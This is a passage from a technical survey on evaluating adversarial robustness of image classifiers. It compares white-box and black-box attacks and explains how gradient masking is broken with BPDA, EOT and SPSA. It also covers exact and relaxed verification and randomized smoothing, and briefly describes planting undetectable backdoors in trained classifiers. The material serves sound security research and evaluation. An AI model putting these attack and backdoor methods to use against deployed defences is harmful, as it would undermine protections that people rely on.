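The copying argument fails when a system uses a secret that stays the same from one query to the next and the tester has neither the secret nor query access, because the tester's copy may give different answers from the real system. Suppose a company picks one of 1,000 image transformations when it installs a classifier and applies it to every picture. A tester who knows everything except the choice, and cannot query the installed system, must find a picture that fools the classifier under many transformations.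 A black-box attacker who can query it might work out which transformation is in use and need to defeat only that one. To restore the argument, the tester needs either the secret or the same query access.

Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. This follows cryptography, where the design of the system is public and only the key has to stay hidden. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to the classifier's output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

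Sometimes an attacker knows a secret that a white-box tester doesn't. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how someone who trains a classifier for a client could keep a key that lets them slightly change any input to get whatever output they choose. To anyone without the key, the classifier looks normally trained, and for some training methods this holds even if they can inspect its parameters. Worst-case robustness is then zero, but a white-box tester without the key may have no efficient way to find the altered inputs.

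### Tests on strongly defended classifiers

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on two versions of the same image classifier, an ordinary one and one whose training included adversarial examples (adversarial training). They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and allowed changes of up to 4/255. Eleven of the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against the ordinary version, and the best reached 90%. No attack reached 17% against the adversarially trained version.

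They then turned to nine defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives attack success rates for four of them.

| Classifier | AutoAttack | Square | Best other black-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| ResNet50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

The expected order holds in every row, though for AutoAttack and Square this is nearly guaranteed because AutoAttack includes a version of Square. The size of the gap is more informative. *StyleAT* (2026), which tests face-recognition systems, reports such gaps as the ratio of black-box to white-box success, where 1 means an attack transfers perfectly. For Square and AutoAttack, the same ratio would be 0.41 on ResNet18 and 0.33 on Swin-L.

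The low figures in the last column are partly due to the attackers' choice of substitute models, which had no defences. When Djilani and colleagues added defended substitutes, the success rate of an attack called BASES on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. This is still less than half of AutoAttack's rate, but it shows that the earlier failure was weak evidence of Swin-L's robustness to black-box attacks. Against an undefended target, switching to defended substitutes lowered success rates by 35 percentage points on average.

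Djilani and colleagues suggest that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness, which fits the overall trend but not every model. A classifier that combines a defended model with an ordinary one came second on the leaderboard, yet several transfer attacks were more successful against it than against much lower-ranked models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary component resembles the attackers' substitute models. The result is consistent with the chain of inequalities, which orders attackers on a single model. One classifier can have 60% white-box and 65% black-box robustness while another has 40% and 90%.

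Other tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly show the same order, with white-box attacks stronger than black-box ones. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), Square, the only black-box attack of the four in AutoAttack, was the weakest. *FrameShield* (2025) found that two query-based attacks did less damage than a white-box attack to a system that detects unusual events in video. Results were closer for a malware detector in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025). Gradient-based attacks succeeded 31.2% to 37.2% of the time, compared with 18.7% to 31.5% for attacks that were black-box or did not use gradients. These tests compare only particular attacks, and the same order would also appear if all the attacks were weak and the white-box ones were slightly stronger.

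### Earlier claims that rested on weak tests

Some older claims of white-box robustness rested on evidence that did not even cover a well-informed black-box attacker. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) examined two defences from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. One randomly replaced some pixels with nearby ones and then smoothed the picture. The other cleaned each picture with a neural network before classifying it. Its developers acknowledged that the white-box attacks in their tests were "oblivious", meaning that the attacker did not know the defence was there.

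An oblivious attacker computes gradients for the classifier alone, so the attack amounts to a transfer attack from the undefended system to the defended one. A black-box attacker who queries the whole system learns more about the defence than an oblivious attacker does. Athalye and Carlini point out that even the black-box threat model lets the attacker know that a defence is in place. They reduced the accuracy of both systems to 0% with changes of at most 4/255, a tighter limit than the developers had used. For the cleaning network, a standard gradient-based attack on the complete system was enough.

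The idea of an oblivious attacker came from a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner, who used it to show that some defences failed even against an attacker that weak. Carlini and colleagues later asked researchers to stop citing the paper to justify tests against oblivious attackers.

Mahmood and colleagues dispute the claim that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, because misleading gradients can make a white-box attack fail without stopping a black-box one. Their objection is correct for particular attacks. They tested nine defences that had mostly been tested against white-box attacks. Their strongest attacker labelled the training pictures with the defended classifier's answers, trained a substitute on them and attacked the substitute with six standard methods. They measured each defence's benefit as its accuracy under attack minus the accuracy of an undefended network under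 the same attack.

Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and seven gained less than 25 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. A small gain can mean that the undefended network already did well, but the defences had plenty of room to improve under one attack on CIFAR-10. A defence called Buffer Zones gained 66.7 points under that attack, so the undefended network's accuracy was at most 33.3%. Buffer Zones relies on secret image transformations and lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. Its classifiers need retraining to work with those transformations, so the secret may be hard to replace.

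Four of the nine were also among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, so the original white-box results overstated their robustness. One of the four, The Odds are Odd, still gained 31.9 points against the black-box attacker on CIFAR-10. It offered some protection against an attacker who lacked its parameters but little against one who had them, so black-box robustness does not imply white-box robustness.

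## Why do black-box attacks sometimes beat white-box attacks?

Most white-box attacks on image classifiers use the model's gradients to decide how to change the picture. If the gradients are zero, random or misleading, the attack can miss failing inputs that a search without gradients would find.

### How a gradient attack works

The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts from the original picture, or from a random point near it, and repeats this update:

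$$x_{i+1} \;=\; \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i}L(f(x_i),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the picture after $i$ updates, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, with one component for each pixel value. The sign function turns each component into +1, −1 or 0, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest member of the permitted set $S(x)$. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, its updates are meant to increase the loss.

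For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 100 out of 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If increasing the brightness increases the loss, the first update moves the pixel to 102. If the gradient keeps its sign, the pixel reaches 108 after four updates. A fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. Tramèr and colleagues give 1,000 as an example of a suitable number of updates.

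Because only the sign of the gradient counts, a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. A pixel whose gradient is exactly zero never moves, and one whose gradient is random noise moves a full step in a random direction.

*Gradient masking* makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs on which the model fails. It can arise by accident. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples from a one-step attack, which makes a single large update. The classifier correctly labelled 71% of unaltered pictures but 88.5% of pictures altered by a one-step attack. PGD with the same budget reduced its accuracy to 0%. Gomes found that in networks like this one, the loss rises steeply close to the original picture and then falls again, so a single large step overshoots the peak.

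Rounding errors can have a similar effect. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot classifiers that often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Limited numerical precision then made some computed gradients zero. A modified loss function solved the problem.

### A loss that is flat almost everywhere

Suppose a classifier receives a single number, the brightness of a picture on a scale from 0 to 1. It answers "light" above 0.45 and "dark" otherwise. The original input is 0.42, the correct answer is "dark", and the attacker may change the input by up to 0.05. The attacker can therefore make the classifier fail with any input between 0.45 and 0.47.

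Let the loss be the brightness, since a brighter input is closer to causing the mistake. The gradient is then 1 everywhere, so with a step size of 0.02, PGD goes from 0.42 to 0.44 to 0.46 and succeeds.

Now the developer adds a defence that rounds the input to the nearest tenth before classifying it. If $r(x)$ is the rounded value, then

$$L(x)=r(x),\qquad L'(x)=0\ \text{ except at } x=0.05,\,0.15,\,0.25,\dots$$

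The loss jumps at the exceptions and has no gradient there. PGD stays at 0.42 however many updates it makes. The defence has changed none of the answers, because inputs above 0.45 still round to 0.5 or more and inputs below 0.45 still round to 0.4 or less. The input now looks robust to PGD from this starting point, although a random guess within the permitted set would succeed one time in five.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

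Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They distinguish three kinds and give a remedy for each.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, often because part of the defence, such as rounding, has no useful derivative. To compute a gradient, software normally runs the model on the input (the forward pass), then works back from the loss to the pixels, combining the derivatives of each part (the backward pass). Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around shattered gradients by keeping the real defence in the forward pass and replacing the part that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Many defences clean up a picture without changing it much, so the approximation can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. In the rounding example, this restores the gradient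 of 1, and PGD again reaches 0.46 in two updates.

The substitution must be made only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. An approximate gradient is occasionally more useful than the true one. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct each picture. Against one of them, attacks with true gradients were the most effective or a close second, but an approximate backward pass sometimes did better at a budget of 16/255.

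*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that use randomness. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_j}(x),y\big)$$

Suppose one pixel's gradient is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in the other 40%. An attack that uses a single draw moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time, but one that averages 100 draws does so only about 2% of the time.

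Averaging also helps against some models that use no randomness. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input can change which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of each picture, ran the attack for longer and corrected an error in its code. Together, these changes reduced the model's accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%.

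*Exploding or vanishing gradients* come from defences that run a long loop of computation on each picture. The backward pass multiplies together one factor per iteration, so after fifty iterations the product is below 10^-15 if each factor is 0.5, and above 600 million if each is 1.5. The attacker can avoid this by reparameterisation, which means searching over a different variable $z$ and submitting $x=h(z)$, where $h$ produces only pictures that the loop would leave unchanged. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through the loop.

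Defense-GAN, for example, uses an image generator trained on handwritten digits. It replaces each picture with the closest one the generator can produce, which it finds through many steps of gradient descent. Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's inputs and found adversarial examples for every picture they tried. A perfect version of the defence would have left these examples unchanged, but the real gradient descent is imprecise and changed them enough to make the attack fail, so the researchers had to use BPDA instead.

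### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no certificates. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

| Defence | Kind of masking | Original result | Accuracy under the new attack |
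| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% accuracy | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | Over 60% accuracy | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | No attack succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | Tested with one-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46% accuracy | 9% |
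| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | Over 95% accuracy for the strongest version | 55% |

The rows are not comparable because the defences were tested on different pictures and with different limits. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, had no obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their developers' claims. Accuracy under attack was 47% for one and 15% for the other.

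Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the model had been trained against a weak attack and so had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

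An attack that ignores a detector can do better than one designed to evade it. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a way of detecting adversarial examples from their distances to neighbouring pictures, though its developers did not propose it as a defence. They tried a gradient attack designed to evade it, which never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the classifier alone, looking for pictures that it mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures. The gradient attack was designed to change the distances to a picture's current neighbours, which are a poor guide when the best solution has different neighbours.

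### Searching without gradients

Score-based attacks estimate which way to move from the model's outputs. Uesato and colleagues used one called SPSA. It picks a random direction $v$ by assigning +1 or −1 to each pixel value, then measures the loss a small distance $\delta$ along that direction and the same distance the opposite way:

$$\hat g \;=\; \frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\;v$$

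To see why this works, suppose the loss is close to linear around $x$, with gradient components $g_1, g_2$ and so on. The fraction is then roughly $\sum_j g_j v_j$. Multiplying by $v_i$ gives the estimate for pixel value $i$:

$$\hat g_i \;\approx\; g_i+\sum_{j\neq i} g_j v_j v_i$$

Each product $v_jv_i$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the sum averages to zero over many random directions and only $g_i$ remains.

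In the rounding example, a distance of 0.05 gives rounded values of 0.5 and 0.4. The estimate is 0.1/0.1 = 1, which is the slope the rounding had hidden. With a distance of 0.01, both values round to 0.4 and the estimate is zero. Gradient-free search gets past the flat steps only if it tests points far enough apart to cross them.

It also takes a lot of computation, because a picture has many thousands of pixel values and the unwanted sum is large unless the attacker averages over many directions. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA for up to 300 steps on an undefended ImageNet classifier. With 256 estimates per step, accuracy was still 29%, which would have made the classifier look partly robust. Reducing accuracy to 0% took 8,192 estimates per step.

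They then tested five defences. The budget was 8/255 for PixelDefend and adversarial training and 2/255 for the others.

| Defence | Earlier kind of attack | Accuracy | Stronger or alternative attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixelDefend | Transfer | 75% | SPSA | Under 10% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Guided denoiser | Transfer | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
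| Random resizing and padding | Gradients for 21 fixed patterns | 36% | Gradients for fresh random patterns | About 1% |
| Adversarial training | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

A black-box search broke only PixelDefend and JPEG compression. PixelDefend uses an image model to turn each picture into a more typical one, and its developers considered a gradient attack on the whole system impractical. SPSA needs only the system's outputs, so the long computation inside doesn't block it, but it does make every query slow, so Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 pictures. Still, their result is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with approximate gradients, and two such different methods are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The two groups' starting figures, 75% and 46%, differ because they refer to different attacks and probably also because Uesato and colleagues built their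 own version of the defence.

The guided denoiser, the cleaning network that Athalye and Carlini also broke, had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 black-box attacks. Its gradients were not masked, and the 75% was high only because the earlier test relied on a transfer attack.

Against adversarial training, the white-box attack PGD was stronger than the black-box attack SPSA, as expected. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, so adding it to the evaluation would hardly have changed the result. Uesato and colleagues take this as evidence, though far from conclusive, that PGD is close to the best possible attack on such a model.

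### What a reversal proves

In its developers' own tests, the adversarially trained thermometer defence kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box transfer attack. The best white-box attacker is still at least as strong as the best black-box attacker, because a white-box attacker could have run the transfer attack too. The white-box attack used in the tests failed to find misclassified inputs that existed for at least 13% of the test pictures.

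The 67% is the tighter upper bound, but it may not be close to the true value, and BPDA later lowered the bound to 30%. When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, that is a reason to improve the white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest examining the images that only the black-box attack broke to find out why the white-box attack missed them.

A white-box attack may also do worse because its code is flawed or it runs for too few steps, rather than because of gradient masking. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used software libraries returned the last picture the attack had reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. One defence, which combined several classifiers, had 48% accuracy when its developers tested it with only ten PGD steps, but 0% with 100 steps.

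The choice of loss also matters. Pintor and colleagues attacked a classifier trained by defensive distillation, which pushes its output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that gradients become numerically unstable. A white-box gradient attack whose loss depended on those probabilities left the classifier with 99% accuracy. Another white-box gradient attack used the raw scores from which the model computes the probabilities, and it reduced accuracy to 0%.

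### Warning signs of a failed search

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a gradient attack has failed to find inputs that exist.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
| --- | --- |
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. | An iterative attack can take the same step and then keep improving, so it has probably got stuck. |
| A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. | The white-box attacker could have run the black-box attack. |
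| With unlimited changes, the attack still fails on some inputs. | The attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. |
| Random sampling finds failing inputs that the attack missed. | Useful gradients should lead to failing inputs more reliably than guessing. |
| A much larger budget does not raise the success rate. | The larger permitted set contains everything in the smaller one and more. |

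Carlini and colleagues recommend testing random sampling on about a hundred inputs, with a few hundred thousand tries on each. They also advise doubling an attack's number of iterations, because if it then succeeds more often, the original number was too low.

The signs do reveal real problems. Gomes tested a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation, which kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Even when allowed unlimited changes to the pictures, PGD still failed on 4% of them. AutoAttack then reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39%.

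But a warning sign doesn't show how far the measured figure is from the truth, and whether it appears can depend on the attack. Pintor and colleagues ran two gradient attacks with unlimited changes on six recent defences, using ten pictures each. Both attacks failed on at least two pictures for every defence, so they called all six evaluations unreliable. Gomes tested one of these defences, a classifier trained with extra unlabelled pictures, using a different version of PGD, which always succeeded when changes were unlimited. AutoAttack left the same classifier with 57% accuracy at 8/255, and Pintor and colleagues had measured 55% and 59%, so their figures were about as good as AutoAttack's despite the warning sign.

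Researchers often cite the absence of these signs as evidence for a defence. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, reports that a new training method for networks that communicate in pulses passes every check on the list. In its tests, iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and accuracy fell as the budget grew. Passing these checks rules out some known mistakes, but it does not prove that the attacks were optimal, since weak attacks can pass them too.

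Gomes found that a defence called Feature Scatter passed almost all the checks for gradient masking, yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 71.5% under a one-step attack, 67.5% under PGD and 67% under SPSA, a black-box attack. Unlimited changes brought accuracy to 0%, and a larger budget lowered it more than a small one. The only irregularity was that SPSA beat PGD by half a point, a difference small enough to be chance.

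A defence can also mislead the black-box search used for comparison. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised models defeated the gradient-free attacks of the time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that consistently shifts the direction a score-based attacker estimates, so averaging over more queries reduces the noise but does not correct the shift. If a defence distorted both a model's gradients and its scores, a white-box attack could beat a black-box one while both missed most of the failing inputs.

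Carlini and colleagues call their own, longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and newer defences have problems that the original five signs were not designed to detect. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, discusses systems that clean images with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. Standard software computed incorrect gradients for these systems until researchers wrote a corrected version. The review found no single procedure for detecting masking that works across deterministic models, randomised models, models that combine text with images, and AI agents.

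## Can worst-case robustness be computed, or bounded from below?

An image classifier has far too many permitted inputs to find the worst case by trying each one. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 brightness values. With a budget of 8/255, each value can move up or down by as many as eight levels, which gives up to 17 options per value and about 10^3,780 permitted pictures. Finding the worst case therefore requires reasoning about all of them at once. A program that does this is called a *verifier*.

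### Why exact computation is hard

Most verifiers work on networks built from *ReLUs* (rectified linear units). A ReLU returns a positive input unchanged, and is then called active, or replaces a negative input with 0, and is then called inactive. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the output is a linear function of the input as long as no ReLU switches between active and inactive. The minimum of a linear function over a range is easy to find.

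Consider a toy classifier with a single input $x$, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1. Its decision margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, is

$$m(x)=1+\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x+0.5).$$

The classifier is right whenever the margin is positive. The range of $x$ splits into three pieces:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x + 0.5) | Margin |
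| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0 | x + 0.5 | 0.5 − x |
| 0 to 1 | x | x + 0.5 | 0.5 |

The smallest margin is 0.5, so no permitted input makes this classifier fail. Two ReLUs have four combinations of active and inactive states, one of which cannot occur here. With $n$ ReLUs there are $2^n$ combinations, so checking each one separately quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows.

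*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a failing input is quick to check once found, but no known method can find one, or rule one out, in reasonable time for every network. Such a method would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe are hard. The result concerns the hardest networks, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

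Katz and colleagues verified 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 ReLUs, which gives about 10^90 combinations of active and inactive states, while earlier tools had handled 10 to 20 ReLUs in a single layer. Their verifier initially lets a ReLU's input and output disagree, then corrects the disagreements one by one. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when this fails, and many ReLUs never need splitting. They proved, among other things, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that small changes to certain inputs do not alter the advice.

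### Exact verification with integer variables

Another approach hands the problem to standard optimisation software. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write each ReLU as a set of linear conditions with one yes-or-no variable. Suppose that a ReLU receives $z$, which lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, and returns $r$. The conditions are

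$$r\ge 0,\qquad r\ge z,\qquad r\le u\,a,\qquad r\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $a=0$, the first and third conditions force $r$ to be 0. If $a=1$, the second and fourth force it to equal $z$. The pixel limits and the requirement that some wrong label score higher than the right one are also linear conditions. The software then either finds a picture that meets all the conditions, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists, which is a certificate. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it would settle every input this way.

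Tjeng and colleagues save time by first working out which ReLUs can switch within the permitted set, since only those need a yes-or-no variable. In one of their networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs might switch for each picture. Verification took about 3.5 seconds per picture, or roughly ten hours for the whole test set on eight processors.

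The verifier checked this network with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It found failing inputs for 4.38% of the test pictures and certified the rest. The upper and lower bounds were therefore equal, and worst-case robustness was exactly 95.62%. This was the first exact value for an MNIST classifier at that limit. Tjeng and colleagues also ran the verifier on networks of the same design trained for larger limits. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

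| Pixel limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact worst-case robustness | Best earlier certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

The true value is known here, so the obscurity can be calculated. PGD overstated robustness by 0.27 percentage points at the smallest limit and by almost ten at the largest. It was most likely to miss a failing input when the smallest harmful change was close to the limit, so that only a small part of the permitted set caused a failure. The earlier certificates understated robustness by more than PGD overstated it.

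The method does not always finish. Tjeng and colleagues also tried an adversarially trained network with the same number of ReLUs, 4,804. About 546 ReLUs per picture might switch, and the average time rose to 136 seconds. Some pictures were still unresolved after 20 minutes, so the network's worst-case robustness was known only to lie between 92.79% and 95.79%. Network size is a poor guide to how long verification will take. A network with only 500 ReLUs was harder to verify than the adversarially trained one, because 298 of them might switch, while the bounds for a network with 48,064 ReLUs were only 0.01 percentage points apart.

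They also verified a CIFAR-10 network with more than 100,000 ReLUs at a limit of 8/255 and found that its worst-case robustness was between 22.40% and 22.71%. This range is narrow, but the network had been trained to be easy to verify and labelled only 27% of unaltered pictures correctly.

### Relaxations and the undecided input

An *incomplete* verifier replaces the network with a simpler approximation whose possible outputs include all of the network's and some it cannot produce. If none of these outputs is a failure, the input is safe. If one is, the failure may be real or may come from the approximation.

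Interval bounds are the cheapest version. The verifier records only the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take. In the toy example, $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Likewise, $x+0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so ReLU(x + 0.5) lies between 0 and 1.5. The lowest margin that these ranges allow is

$$1+0-1.5=-0.5.$$

Since this is negative, the verifier certifies nothing, even though the true minimum is 0.5. The intervals don't record that both ReLUs receive the same $x$, so the calculation combined a value of 0 for ReLU(x), which requires $x$ to be at most 0, with 1.5 for ReLU(x + 0.5), which requires $x$ to be 1.

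When a certificate fails on an input that is safe, an attack will also fail, since no allowed change to the input makes the model fail. A researcher who has only these two results cannot tell whether the input is safe or the attack was too weak, so the input is left undecided. The share of undecided inputs in a test set is the gap between the upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks and the lower bound from certificates.

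A tighter relaxation can settle the example. If the variable $a$ in the conditions above may take any value between 0 and 1, the ReLU's output can lie anywhere in a triangle whose upper edge is a straight line:

$$r\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

For the second ReLU, $l=-0.5$ and $u=1.5$, so its output is at most $0.75(x+1)$. The margin is then at least $1+\max(0,x)-0.75(x+1)$, which is smallest at $x=0$, where it equals 0.25. Because this bound is positive, the input is certified. The bound is still only half the true minimum of 0.5. If the constant were 0.7 instead of 1, the true minimum would be 0.2 but the relaxed one would be −0.05, and the input would be undecided again.

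Splitting the range at $x=0$ removes the error. On the left half the first ReLU is always inactive, and on the right half both are always active. The triangle relaxation then gives exactly 0.2 on each half. Modern verifiers alternate between relaxing and splitting, a method called *branch and bound*. It is complete, but the number of splits can grow exponentially.

Without splitting, better relaxations give limited gains. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues used more than 22 processor-years to compute the best result that a large family of relaxations could give. That result closed little of the gap between existing relaxed verifiers and PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter relaxation of single ReLUs that gets past this limit and certifies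 substantially more inputs.

Lower bounds from incomplete verifiers can be far below the true distance, even for small networks. Tjeng and colleagues compared these bounds with the smallest harmful change to MNIST pictures. With the per-pixel measure, the best lower bound was less than half the true distance. At that ratio, a network that is safe up to 0.1 would be certified only up to about 0.05.

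### Training a network to be certified

Since some networks are much easier to verify than others, researchers began to train networks to be easy to verify. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst picture an attack can find, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified training* instead reduces an upper bound, which can be calculated with intervals, for example. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), the loosest relaxations work best for this purpose, apparently because they give training a smoother loss. Networks trained on these upper bounds alone are easy to certify but less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the best recent methods combine the adversarial and certified losses.

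In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design when the student's input is under attack. A second term in the loss keeps the student's interval bounds tight. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, the teacher's accuracy was 88.67% on clean pictures and 72.41% under AutoAttack, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. The student's accuracy was 79.21% on clean pictures and 68.39% under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 65.08%.

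The student's worst-case robustness is therefore known to within 3.3 percentage points. The teacher may be more robust than the student or much less robust. De Palma reports that worst-case robustness is also hard to determine for adversarially trained networks in general, despite steady progress in verifiers.

Another approach is to restrict the network's design. In a *1-Lipschitz* network, no score can change by more than the size of the change to the input. If every pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$, the right label's score can fall by at most $\epsilon$ and any other can rise by at most $\epsilon$. If the right label's margin over every other label is above $2\epsilon$, that margin certifies that no allowed change can alter the prediction, and checking it requires only one run of the network. However, the network cannot represent many useful functions, because they change faster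 than the 1-Lipschitz limit allows.

### Randomised smoothing

None of these methods had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified a classifier without analysing its network at all. They turn an ordinary classifier $f$ into a *smoothed* classifier $g$ that adds random noise to the picture many times and returns the label $f$ gives most often:

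$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\eta$ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each brightness value. If the most common label has probability at least $p_A$ and every other label has probability at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every picture within a distance

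$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. Setting $p_B=1-p_A$ simplifies the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

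The proof uses the most fragile classifier that fits the known probability. Suppose $f$ calls 90% of the noisy copies "cat". The attacker moves the picture in some direction, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The attacker does best if the 10% of copies that are not "cat" all lie on the side the picture is moving towards, behind a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. This boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the original picture, a distance of 0.64. After a move of 0.3, the boundary is 0.34 away, and about 75% of the copies are still on the "cat" side. The share falls to one half only after a move of 0.64. Any other classifier that fits the 90% would still call at least as many copies "cat" after the same move.

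The probabilities alone can't guarantee a radius larger than $R$, because the base classifier could be this most fragile one. A real network is usually less fragile, so the smoothed classifier may be safe well beyond $R$.

The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values. A radius of 0.64 allows a single value to change by 163 levels out of 255 if no other value changes. If the change is spread evenly over all the values, the same radius allows only about three levels per value in a CIFAR-10 picture and less than half a level in an ImageNet photograph. A smoothing certificate at 0.64 and a certificate at 8/255 per pixel therefore cover very different sets of changes.

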